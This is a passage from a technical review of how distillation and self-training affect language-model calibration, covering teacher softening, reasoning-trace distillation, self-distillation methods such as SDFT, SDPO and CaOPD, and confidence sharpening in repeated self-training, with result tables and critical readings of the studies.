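Their explanation treats an overconfident teacher as a mixture of a calibrated distribution, with weight $1-k$, and a one-hot label, with weight $k$. If the loss gives the teacher a weight of $\lambda$ and the correct label $1-\lambda$, the calibrated part gets only $\lambda(1-k)$. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $k = 0.5$, that is 0.4, and the other 0.6 acts like a one-hot label. The teacher's extra information about similar classes then has half the influence the developer intended. The argument assumes that the teacher's top choice is right, so it applies less to confident mistakes, where the one-hot part points to the wrong class.

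These results make softening a teacher look worthwhile for the students' accuracy, but they are not evidence about the students' calibration, let alone that of language models.

A study of text classifiers gets closer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, distilled BERT, an older language model that they fine-tuned as a classifier, into smaller versions. They changed the teacher in two ways. First, they retrained it with a loss that rewards uncertainty on examples it finds hard. Then, wherever its top choice $k^*$ was still wrong, they moved some probability from that choice to the right answer $y$:

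$$\delta = \min\{0.5\,q(k^*),\; 0.7\,(q(k^*) - q(y))\}.$$

If the teacher gives a wrong class a probability of 0.60 and the right class 0.20, the formula shifts 0.28 between them, so the student's targets become 0.32 for the wrong class and 0.48 for the right one.

The retrained teacher was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one, but its students were better. A four-layer student's average accuracy over five tasks rose from 88.2 to 92.5 percent, and most of the gain came from retraining the teacher. Confidence also became better at separating right from wrong answers on Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, with the AUROC rising from 0.83 to 0.92.

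The calibration figures are harder to interpret. One comparison computes ECE only on wrong predictions. On Banking77, the new student scored 0.277, while three other distillation methods scored between 0.747 and 0.858. But accuracy on wrong predictions is zero in every bin, so this ECE is just the mean confidence on errors. A model could also lower it by becoming less confident about everything. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, one of the older methods did slightly better than the new one, which fits the finding that the new method helps less when there are few classes.

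The second change uses the correct answers to fix the teacher's mistakes, which temperature scaling can't do. Together with the probe study, this suggests that a teacher's uncertainty is most useful to a student after someone has checked it against the correct answers. Xi and colleagues' probe labels for stated confidence relied on the same kind of check. None of these studies tested whether calibrating a teacher's token probabilities improves a student that writes long answers.

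### Reasoning traces with better answers and worse steps

Much current distillation uses reasoning traces, in which the teacher writes out its steps before the answer. A trace contains many claims, but the usual calibration metrics score only the final answer.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 write solutions to medical exam questions, then used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on those solutions. They tested the student on 1,273 other questions from the same exam collection, MedQA. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, checked each reasoning step separately for factual errors and was told to ignore the step's tone.

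| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, majority of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| ECE | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.106 |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |

The teacher's own traces had errors in 17.3 percent of steps, so the student did not simply copy its teacher's mistakes. The error rate rose from 22.1 to 37.5 percent even among the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly in the trace that the judge checked.

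Two other judging models gave lower absolute rates, but the direction of the difference is well supported. It was the same for all the judges, for a judge that couldn't see the correct option, and for a clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The expert found errors in 27.4 percent of the original model's steps and 40.7 percent of the student's.

Jiang and colleagues found that, of the 159 questions the majority vote newly got right, 123 were ones where the right option had been the original model's runner-up. A small shift among the four options is enough to win such a vote, even if some claims in the trace are false. Accuracy in the vote also rose by more than ECE fell, so higher accuracy alone could explain the better calibration if the original model was overconfident.

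The student's steps became less reliable after distillation, but its overall rate of hedging barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42, so readers had no warning of the decline. Within a trace, hedges were still informative, since a hedged step was 23 points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, compared with 25 points before distillation. Imitating the teacher's wording would produce this pattern, because the student would hedge at a rate unrelated to its own error rate.

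The study also ruled out the explanation that the student picks an answer first and then writes reasoning to justify it. After distillation, the probability that the model assigned, before any reasoning, to the option it would eventually choose fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and the model settled on its answer later in the trace.

The harm was smaller or absent in other cases. Errors rose by only 6 to 8 points in larger Qwen3 students after distillation. In the weaker Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 48.6 to 67.6 percent and step errors fell from 56.5 to 49.1 percent. On grade-school science questions, where the reasoning is short, step errors hardly changed. The harm seems to occur only when the student can already imitate expert prose and the subject is one in which a correct option leaves most of the explanation unchecked.

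### Confidence before, during and after the reasoning

When a model reasons at length, its confidence can guide decisions at several points, and distillation can affect each one differently. Li and colleagues examined this by comparing SFT, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The SFT model was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B that ended in correct answers. The on-policy model had the same teacher, which, unlike the teacher in some methods, had no access to the solution.

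Their confidence score is the average of $-\log p$ over the 20 most probable next tokens. It is high when one token dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. For example, with two tokens instead of 20, an even split scores 0.69 and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 scores 2.31. Because the score isn't a probability, the comparison can measure discrimination but not overconfidence.

A useful score taken before the reasoning starts would be higher on problems the model goes on to solve than on those it doesn't. The table gives the AUROC for this comparison, and the average covers four tests.

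| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 0.729 | 0.613 |
| SFT on teacher traces | 0.526 | 0.520 | 0.580 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 0.694 | 0.734 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 0.382 | 0.255 |

SFT lowered the average AUROC almost to chance. About three quarters of that drop came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the AUROC fell by just 0.033, so the evidence that SFT on teacher traces harms this early signal is weak. The advantage of on-policy distillation and the reversal under reinforcement learning are both large on MATH500 and more likely to be real.

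A system can save computation by abandoning a solution partway through the reasoning when confidence drops. Li and colleagues averaged the confidence score over a moving window and stopped any solution whose average fell below a threshold. The table gives the accuracy of the remaining solutions, first with the full token budget and then with 30 percent of it.

| Test | SFT | On-policy distillation |
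|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 20.8% → 26.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 15.1% → 23.7% | 18.5% → 23.5% |
| MATH500 | 68.5% → 73.2% | 72.6% → 79.2% |

On the two competitions, SFT gave the best signal for stopping early, while the reinforcement learning model gained only 1.3 and 3.0 points. On MATH500, on-policy distillation gained more than SFT. In the SFT model, correct solutions had higher confidence than wrong ones through most of the reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which trains every token of the trace and so keeps small local changes in confidence meaningful.

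The on-policy model was at first more confident on correct solutions, but partway through it became more confident on wrong ones. This may be because the teacher scores each token given everything the student has already written. Near the end of a wrong solution, the next token may be easy to predict from the earlier mistake, so the teacher's probabilities are sharp and the student learns to be confident there. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

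The comparison also can't separate the effect of probabilities from the effect of text. The SFT and on-policy versions differ in whether the student sees the teacher's probabilities, in who writes the solutions, and in whether a filter removes the wrong ones. Training a student on the same filtered teacher traces, but with the teacher's full probabilities, would isolate the first difference.

The late reversal after the reasoning makes the on-policy model's average confidence misleading. A majority vote among the tenth of its solutions with the highest average confidence was right 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.5 percent for a vote among all its solutions. Measuring confidence over only the first 60 percent of each solution raised the filtered vote's accuracy to 55.0 percent, still lower than that of the unfiltered vote.

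## On-policy distillation from a better-informed teacher

In Li and colleagues' comparison, the on-policy teacher was a larger model that was given only the problem. Several methods from 2026 instead use the same network as student and teacher, but add something helpful to the teacher's prompt, such as a correct solution. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that the student then learns to be as certain as a model that was given the solution. They say this makes overconfidence worse, but in their main results accuracy rose more than confidence did.

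### One model in two roles

The study covers two methods. In Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the teacher's prompt includes the dataset's reference answer as a worked example. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the student makes several attempts, a program checks them, and a successful one goes into the teacher's prompt as the "Correct solution". Other versions give the teacher feedback, such as an error message.

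The student writes a response $y$ to the prompt $x$ without the extra material $z$. The response ends with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". Student and teacher then each assign probabilities to every next token of that response, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z, y_{<t})\bigr)\right].$$

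This is the reverse KL divergence, because the student's distribution comes first. It heavily penalizes the student for assigning high probability to tokens that the teacher assigns very low probability.

The summed divergence includes the tokens that state the student's confidence. Suppose the student can write only "0.4" or "1.0" and gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives "1.0" a probability of 0.95. The divergence at that token is 0.83. If the student raises its probability of "1.0" to 0.90, the divergence drops to 0.02 whether or not the student's answer was right, because the loss has no term for correctness.

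### A question the student solves 40 percent of the time

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about the mismatch between what the teacher and the student know. Suppose the student solves a question 40 percent of the time, and the teacher gets a hint. A third of the time, the hint is good and raises the teacher's success rate to 90 percent. The rest of the time, it is misleading and lowers the rate to 15 percent. On average, the teacher also succeeds 40 percent of the time.

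In the proposition about missing information, the student can't tell whether the teacher's chance of success is 0.90 or 0.15. Its best prediction is the average, 0.40, which is also its own success rate, so a student that learned to predict 0.40 would be calibrated. But it would still miss the teacher's probability by 0.50 or 0.25, however long it trained. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) derives a similar gap for each token and uses it to explain why the divergence between student and teacher stops falling partway through training. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), the useful part of the teacher's signal dominates early in training, and later the student starts to memorize links between particular questions and their solutions. A separate, larger teacher that sees only the question doesn't create this gap. However, Jha and Kumar (2026) note in *CADENCE* that matching such a teacher's entropy helps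 calibration only if the teacher is calibrated.

The hints also make the teacher's answers more predictable. If the question has one plausible wrong answer, the student's answers have an entropy of 0.67, while the teacher's have an average entropy of 0.39 across the two kinds of hint. Zhang and colleagues conclude that matching the teacher forces the student to become more certain.

The remaining proposition concerns developers' tendency to choose helpful context and avoid misleading hints. With only good hints, the teacher succeeds 90 percent of the time. A student that learned to state the teacher's chance of success would say 0.90 but be right 40 percent of the time, making it overconfident by 0.50.

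A lower-entropy teacher does not necessarily make the student more certain. *PAST* (2026) gives a counterexample for the forward KL divergence. The student outputs a string of random bits and succeeds if they are all the same. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's string and outputs that bit every time, so it is completely certain and always succeeds. But the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's predictions average to the same even split as the student's, and training does not change the student.

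With reverse KL, the best student follows the geometric average of the teacher's probabilities rather than the arithmetic average. For the question with two kinds of hint, this lowers the probability of the right answer only from 40.0 to 39.6 percent. If the hints made the teacher 99 percent sure of either the right or the wrong answer, with the same average of 40 percent, the student's probability for the right answer would fall to 28 percent and its probability for the wrong answer would rise from 60 to 72 percent. Reverse KL can therefore sharpen a student's probabilities, but the effect is noticeable only when the teacher is close to certain.

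The selection argument is more robust, but it assumes that the teacher's stated confidence reflects its own chance of success. During training, the teacher scores the confidence line after reading the student's answer, which may be wrong. If the teacher compared this answer with the solution, it would give wrong answers a low confidence, and the student would get a useful signal. The proofs don't establish whether a real teacher does this or reports its own chance of success.

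### How a solution changes the teacher's wording

A model sounds more certain when it has a solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 maths problems that it usually failed. They counted how often it used ten words that tend to mark doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

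| Extra material in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Much of the drop in doubt words comes from shorter responses, but the rate per token also fell by two thirds when the teacher saw the full solution. When the teacher saw the solution without its reasoning, the model became far more accurate and hedged almost as often as before. This fits the view in *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, that the harm depends on how much the extra information presupposes the solution.

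Imitating the confident style lowered accuracy. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without help and the other written with the full solution. Accuracy on MATH500 fell only slightly with the first set, from 92.2 to 90.9 percent, but dropped to 65.5 percent with the second. SDPO with full solutions also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40 percent. Doubt words are not confidence scores, but if stated confidence held steady while accuracy fell this far, overconfidence would increase sharply.

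### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

Zhang and colleagues chose two tasks on which self-distillation improves accuracy. One is a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions, and the other tests whether a model calls the right software tool with the right inputs. They started from Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, both already post-trained and very overconfident.

They measured discrimination by strict pairwise ranking, the probability that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one. Unlike AUROC, it gives no credit for ties. Each cell in the table gives three values, for the starting model, the model after SDFT and the model after SDPO.

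| Model and task | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap, points | Strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 31.0 / 49.1 / 80.6% | 89.7 / 97.2 / 93.5% | 58.7 / 48.1 / 12.9 | 0.307 / 0.387 / 0.571 |
| Qwen, tool use | 64.7 / 67.6 / 66.2% | 97.1 / 99.6 / 97.3% | 32.4 / 32.0 / 31.1 | 0.396 / 0.085 / 0.504 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 33.8 / 45.2 / 63.0% | 83.1 / 88.2 / 94.9% | 49.3 / 43.0 / 31.9 | 0.488 / 0.397 / 0.505 |
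| Olmo, tool use | 54.4 / 67.6 / 68.0% | 91.1 / 98.1 / 98.5% | 36.7 / 30.5 / 30.5 | 0.351 / 0.503 / 0.494 |

Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the starting models, as the theory predicts. But the overconfidence gap shrank in all eight, which contradicts the paper's statement that distillation widened it. The results still support a weaker claim, that the gaps would have shrunk by up to 12 points more if confidence had stayed at its starting level.

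The effect on discrimination varied. SDFT left Qwen with almost none on tool use, where strict ranking fell from 0.396 to 0.085. Almost every answer had a confidence of 1, and even with half credit for ties, the AUROC could be at most 0.54. For Olmo on the same task, strict ranking improved from 0.351 to 0.503. SDPO improved discrimination in all four cases.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The SDFT accuracies on tool use are all multiples of 1/68, so the test probably had only 68 questions, and Qwen's gain was two more right answers. Two SDPO runs have a reported ECE slightly below the overconfidence gap, which can't happen if both figures come from the same answers.

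A comparison with GRPO also casts doubt on the better-informed teacher as the cause. GRPO uses no such teacher, yet Qwen's ECE was similar after GRPO and SDPO, at 0.169 and 0.157 on chemistry and 0.304 and 0.298 on tool use. Olmo's ECE was higher after GRPO than after SDPO on chemistry, but lower on tool use. Much of the remaining overconfidence may have been there from the start and gone uncorrected by either method.

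The gap did widen when the test came from a different domain than the training. After SDFT on tool use, Olmo's gap on chemistry rose from 49.3 to 57.4 points. In the other three combinations of model and unfamiliar task, it widened by less than a point. Confidence on the new task rose by more than accuracy in every combination except Olmo trained on chemistry and tested on tool use, where both fell and accuracy fell slightly more.

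### Replacing the teacher's number

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD), which trains the student to state its own success rate. For each question, the student makes $K$ attempts without the extra material, and a program marks each attempt $a_k$ as right ($R = 1$) or wrong ($R = 0$). The target is the share of right attempts:

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, a_k).$$

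For the question that the student solves 40 percent of the time, three of eight attempts might be correct, which gives an estimate of 0.375. CaOPD replaces the confidence stated in the student's response and in the teacher's prompt with this number. It leaves the reasoning and the answer unchanged, and it updates the estimate as the student improves. SDPO already generates the attempts, while SDFT needs $K$ extra attempts per question.

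Most of the training effect must come from the number in the teacher's prompt. In ordinary SFT, overwriting a token changes the training target. Here the target is the teacher's whole distribution, and overwriting the student's number changes only the context for later tokens. The student learns to write 0.375 because having that number in the prompt makes the teacher give it a high probability.

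The same copying could explain the high confidence after ordinary SDFT. The worked example in the teacher's prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher may repeat that number regardless of the student's answer. SDPO's prompt also includes the confidence from the successful attempt. Deleting the confidence line but keeping the solution would separate the effect of having the solution from the effect of copying the number.

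CaOPD lowered the ECE in every case with little or no loss of accuracy. The last column gives the Brier score of a model whose stated confidence always equals its overall accuracy.

| Model, task and method | Accuracy without → with CaOPD | ECE without → with CaOPD | Gap with CaOPD, points | Brier score with CaOPD | Constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry, SDFT | 49.1 → 50.0% | 0.486 → 0.266 | −11.8 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
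| Qwen, tool use, SDFT | 67.6 → 70.6% | 0.321 → 0.228 | −0.7 | 0.242 | 0.208 |
| Olmo, chemistry, SDFT | 45.2 → 44.8% | 0.429 → 0.176 | +8.1 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| Olmo, tool use, SDFT | 67.6 → 72.1% | 0.304 → 0.177 | +17.0 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Qwen, chemistry, SDPO | 80.6 → 80.3% | 0.157 → 0.141 | −3.3 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| Qwen, tool use, SDPO | 66.2 → 70.9% | 0.298 → 0.133 | −5.7 | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| Olmo, chemistry, SDPO | 63.0 → 64.0% | 0.286 → 0.241 | +22.7 | 0.210 | 0.230 |
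| Olmo, tool use, SDPO | 68.0 → 67.6% | 0.314 → 0.180 | +11.0 | 0.197 | 0.219 |

Strict ranking also improved in all eight cases, to between 0.555 and 0.669. In one example, the SDFT and CaOPD models both added unrequested settings to a call that looks up a Bible verse, which made the call wrong. The SDFT model stated a confidence of 1.00 and the CaOPD model 0.10.

The results with SDFT are less impressive than the drop in ECE suggests. In three of the four cases, the Brier score was worse than a constant confidence would give. On tool use, Qwen's gap was only −0.7 points because overconfidence on some answers cancelled underconfidence on others, and its ECE was still 0.228. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became badly underconfident, with an average confidence of about 0.3 and an accuracy of about 58 percent.

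With SDPO, CaOPD beat the constant in all four cases. It also avoided the accuracy loss that came with RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that rewards calibrated confidence. On chemistry, RLCR gave Qwen almost the same ECE (0.143) but an accuracy of only 65.8 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tried between 1 and 32 attempts per question and found that eight were enough. Accuracy hardly changed with the number of attempts, but the model stayed overconfident with four or fewer. They attribute this to coarse targets, since a single attempt can give only 0 or 1. That explains why the model would fail to learn intermediate values, but not why it would be overconfident, because the targets average out to the true success rate for any number of attempts.

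CaOPD can also work without a program that checks answers. Zhang and colleagues instead used how well the student's attempts agreed with an answer from the better-informed teacher. With SDFT, this change raised Qwen's ECE only from 0.266 to 0.271 on chemistry and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use.

### New tasks and continued training

Zhang and colleagues describe CaOPD as teaching a general skill of turning internal uncertainty into a number. Their tests on unfamiliar tasks support this in only one direction.

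| Model, training task → test task | ECE at start | ECE after SDFT | ECE after CaOPD | Confidence and accuracy after CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tool use → chemistry | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.358 | 33.4%, 44.3% |
| Olmo, tool use → chemistry | 0.492 | 0.574 | 0.371 | 75.2%, 38.1% |
| Qwen, chemistry → tool use | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.307 | 95.4%, 64.7% |
| Olmo, chemistry → tool use | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.320 | 86.4%, 54.4% |

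After CaOPD on chemistry, Qwen stated an average confidence of 38 percent on chemistry questions but 95 percent on tool use, close to the 97 percent it stated before training. The training had lowered the confidence it stated on chemistry questions, or perhaps on any prompt in the same format. ECE improved most when Qwen was trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, but even then its strict ranking was no better than after SDFT (0.348 against 0.353).

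Zhang and colleagues also trained models on one task and then on the other. Qwen learned tool use first and chemistry second, and its ECE on chemistry was 0.126 with CaOPD and 0.513 with SDFT. They say that CaOPD prevents "calibration forgetting", but they tested each model on the task it had learned last, and detecting forgetting would require testing it on the first task again. CaOPD also did poorly in one run, in which Olmo learned chemistry and then tool use. Olmo's mean confidence on tool use was 42.7 percent, though its accuracy was 67.6 percent, and its Brier score was worse than with SDFT.

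Calibration is harder for agents that carry out long tasks, because their confidence has to predict whether the whole task will succeed. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that tested this kind of calibration on task histories generated by a distilled student.

### Whose success the number should predict

In CaOPD, the model states its confidence after answering, but the training target for that confidence is its success rate on the question. If the success rate is 40 percent, right and wrong answers both get a target of 40 percent. The model can learn which questions are hard, but this target doesn't teach it to recognize a wrong answer to a question it often gets right.

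Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that the target should depend on when the model states its confidence. Before the model reasons, it can predict only its chance of solving the problem, so the target should be its success rate. After it answers, the target should be whether that answer is correct. They used reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence at both points, and found that matching each statement to its own target helped most on tests unlike the training data. CalibSFT, Wang and colleagues' method, instead mixes the two targets, so that for the same question a correct answer has a target 0.5 higher than a wrong one.

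In the SFT experiments of Xi and colleagues, labels ranked by success rate also gave worse results on unseen datasets than labels ranked by the probe's score. Questions that the model almost never answered correctly accounted for 92 percent of the gap in Brier score. Sampling noise in the success rate is greatest on questions of medium difficulty, so more attempts per question would probably not have closed the gap.

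## Self-training and rejection sampling: where sharpening comes from

A model can also train on its own answers, without a better-informed teacher. On average, a single pass over exact samples from the model's own distribution does not change the model or make it more confident, even though training on an answer makes that answer more likely. Sharpening comes from what developers add, such as repeated passes, samplers that leave out unlikely tokens, and filters that keep only some of the answers.

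### Exact samples have no average effect

When a model trains on an answer $y$ that it sampled itself, the average direction of the SFT update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. Sumit and colleagues use this identity to argue that self-training doesn't have to sharpen a model.

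Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. Training on a sample of A pushes A's logit up by 0.3, and training on a sample of B pushes it down by 0.7. The average push is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$.

This result does not depend on which answer is right, so training on exact samples should neither improve nor worsen calibration on average. It covers only the average update at the model's current parameters. A real run uses a finite sample, which still moves the parameters randomly.

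### Repeated passes and truncated samples

The argument fails on a second pass over the samples, because the model has changed since it produced them. Suppose the model answered ten questions like the one above, sampling A on seven and B on three. Before training, scaling up all the logits slightly would lower the loss at a rate of 0.25 on each A question and raise it at a rate of 0.59 on each B question. Both totals are 1.78, so they cancel and there is no net pressure to sharpen.

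Suppose the first pass moves each logit by the amounts given above. The probability of A is now 0.76 on the seven A questions and 0.54 on the three B questions. Enlarging the logits would lower the loss at a rate of 0.28 on each A question and raise it at a rate of 0.08 on each B question, for totals of 1.94 and 0.24. The second pass can therefore lower the loss by making the model more confident in general, although training has given it no information about which answers are right.

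Truncated sampling sharpens a model more directly. Top-p sampling at 0.95, a common setting, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities total at least 0.95. If one token has a probability of 0.96, the sampler picks it every time, and training on these samples pushes the model's probability for that token towards 1.

Sampling at a temperature below 1 also sharpens the model's distribution, as it does in distillation, and in self-training the effect compounds with each round. If a model samples from itself at a temperature of 0.9 and fits those samples perfectly in each of five rounds, its final distribution equals the original one at temperature $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

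### Five rounds of self-training on Qwen3-1.7B

Sumit and colleagues measured the effects of repeated passes and truncation. They began with Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning mode off, and 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. In each round, the current model answered every question once, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, and then trained on its own answers for two passes with LoRA. The resulting model answered the same questions in the next round. They ran five rounds with each of three random seeds and tested the models on 600 separate MMLU questions.

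The starting model was so overconfident that any change that made it less confident would have lowered its ECE. They therefore calibrated it first, with a temperature of about 10.5, and applied the same temperature to the final models. They defined drift as mean confidence minus accuracy at that temperature.

| | Start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.567 |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
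| Drift from the calibrated start | – | +0.049 |
| Average precision | 0.782 | 0.741 |
| Accuracy of the most confident fifth | 0.867 | 0.800 |

Confidence rose while accuracy and AUROC hardly changed. Most of this would not have shown up without the calibrated start, because the raw ECE rose by only 0.015.

The last two rows qualify the conclusion that self-training changes a model's temperature but not its knowledge. Average precision, a ranking measure that gives most weight to the most confident answers, fell clearly in every seed. Among the 120 most confident answers, the number correct fell from 104 to 96. Changing the temperature would lower the model's confidence in these answers but would not reliably move the errors down the ranking.

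The calibration errors are also harder to interpret than the drift. After five rounds, the ECE was 0.090 with the old temperature and 0.089 with a new one fitted on labelled answers. Both figures come from halves of 300 questions. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.06 on so few questions, so small differences mean little.

To find the cause of the sharpening, they tracked the average entropy of the token probabilities in the model's own training answers. It fell from 0.293 to 0.117 over four rounds, so the model kept 79.5 percent of its entropy per round. It kept 85.6 percent with top-p switched off, and 94.4 percent when it trained for a single pass instead of two. Less training explains only part of the benefit of a single pass, because a control run with the same number of steps, which trained twice on half of the answers, kept 88.1 percent.

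With a single pass and no truncation, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later. The zero-gradient argument predicts this, but the run had only one seed.

Truncation also reinforced itself. At the start, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73 percent of steps, so truncation left only that token to sample. After five rounds, this was true at 90 percent of steps.

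The run with flat entropy became underconfident on the exam, ending with a drift of −0.073. This result fits less neatly, because if training on exact samples has no average effect, it should not shift exam confidence either way. Sumit and colleagues suggest that confidence falls when training puts more weight on tokens the model is unsure of. Random movement of the parameters is another possible cause, and one seed isn't enough to tell the two apart.

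### What the remedies changed

They also tested other researchers' remedies, most of which were proposed to prevent models from collapsing when trained repeatedly on generated text. Truncated cross-entropy skips tokens whose predicted probability is already above a set threshold, and an entropy bonus rewards spread-out predictions. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, and label smoothing moves part of the target away from the sampled token. Reference answers are the correct answers supplied with the dataset.

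| Change to the loop | Seeds | Entropy kept per round | AUROC | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.795 | 0.704 | +0.049 |
| One pass | 3 | 0.944 | 0.727 | −0.017 |
| Half of the answers, two passes | 3 | 0.881 | 0.721 | −0.003 |
| No truncation | 1 | 0.856 | 0.705 | +0.026 |
| One pass, no truncation | 1 | 1.003 | 0.703 | −0.073 |
| Two samples per question, no truncation | 3 | 0.902 | 0.742 | −0.069 |
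| Four samples per question, no truncation | 1 | 0.919 | 0.737 | −0.129 |
| Four samples per question, top-p | 1 | 0.856 | 0.746 | −0.094 |
| Truncated cross-entropy, threshold 0.9 | 3 | 0.833 | 0.714 | −0.019 |
| Truncated cross-entropy, threshold 0.95 | 1 | 0.797 | 0.716 | +0.006 |
| Entropy bonus | 3 | 0.858 | 0.715 | 0.000 |
| Focal loss | 3 | 0.969 | 0.742 | −0.132 |
| Stronger focal loss | 1 | 1.250 | 0.743 | −0.200 |
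| Focal loss and 5% reference answers | 1 | 1.118 | 0.731 | −0.196 |
| Label smoothing | 1 | 1.596 | 0.699 | −0.193 |
| 25% reference answers | 1 | 1.162 | 0.730 | −0.139 |
| 50% reference answers | 3 | 1.313 | 0.720 | −0.190 |
| Only the more confident half of the answers | 1 | 0.830 | 0.725 | +0.046 |

Training for one pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus kept the model close to its initial, calibrated state, but none significantly improved the AUROC. Focal loss and using two samples per question improved it but made the model underconfident. Accuracy stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 throughout.

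Two samples per question may improve the ranking because they agree where the model is sure and often differ where it is not. Training then lowers confidence mainly on the uncertain questions. Focal loss might just have the same effect as training less, since its AUROC was not significantly better than that of the run on half of the answers. The significance tests do not correct for multiple comparisons.

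Replacing half of the answers with reference answers is a standard defence against collapse. It gave a large improvement in raw ECE, 0.072, but measured from a calibrated starting point, it left the model badly underconfident. Many of the reference answers were probably facts the model did not know, and training on such facts also lowered confidence in the OpenBookQA experiment.

Keeping only the model's most confident answers had the opposite effect. The run that kept a random half is the fair comparison, and it had almost no drift.

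Focal loss mostly shifts the overall level of confidence, so a temperature can correct it. Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature without new labels by matching the model's average entropy on the exam questions to that of the calibrated starting model. This lowered the focal-loss model's ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, making it about as well calibrated as the standard loop. Its ranking was also better, with an AUROC of 0.750 after rescaling, against 0.699 for the standard loop. The same recalibration lowered the ECE of the run with two samples per question, which already had an AUROC of 0.742, from 0.112 to 0.089.

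Matching the old entropy makes sense only if accuracy stays the same, as it did here. If self-training made a model much more accurate, its confidence should rise too, and this method would prevent that.

### Unfiltered samples can improve code

On programming tasks, self-training changes more than a model's overall confidence. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 competition problems, then trained the same model on all the solutions, right or wrong. After this training, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruct model solved 55.3 percent of new problems in one attempt, up from 42.4 percent. The other five models they tested also improved.

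They explain this by how truncation affects different points in a program. If $S$ is the set of tokens that the sampler keeps at some point, the training loss includes the term

$$-\log \sum_{a \in S} \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which falls as the model moves probability into $S$. Where the syntax allows only one continuation, $S$ may hold a single token, and the model becomes almost certain of it. Where several approaches are possible, $S$ holds several tokens, and a high sampling temperature makes their probabilities more even. The model becomes sharper at some points and keeps its options open at others.

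No single temperature can do this. When only its temperature was changed, the original model scored between 41.3 and 43.5 percent. The gains also didn't depend on good training data. In one run with a temperature of 2 and no truncation, about 62 percent of the sampled texts contained no usable code, but the score rose to 48.1 percent.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it is unclear whether the model's probabilities became better at predicting which programs work. Unfiltered self-training does not always help. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), it made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worse at coding, while training on answers the model had checked made it better.

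### Choosing confident or popular answers

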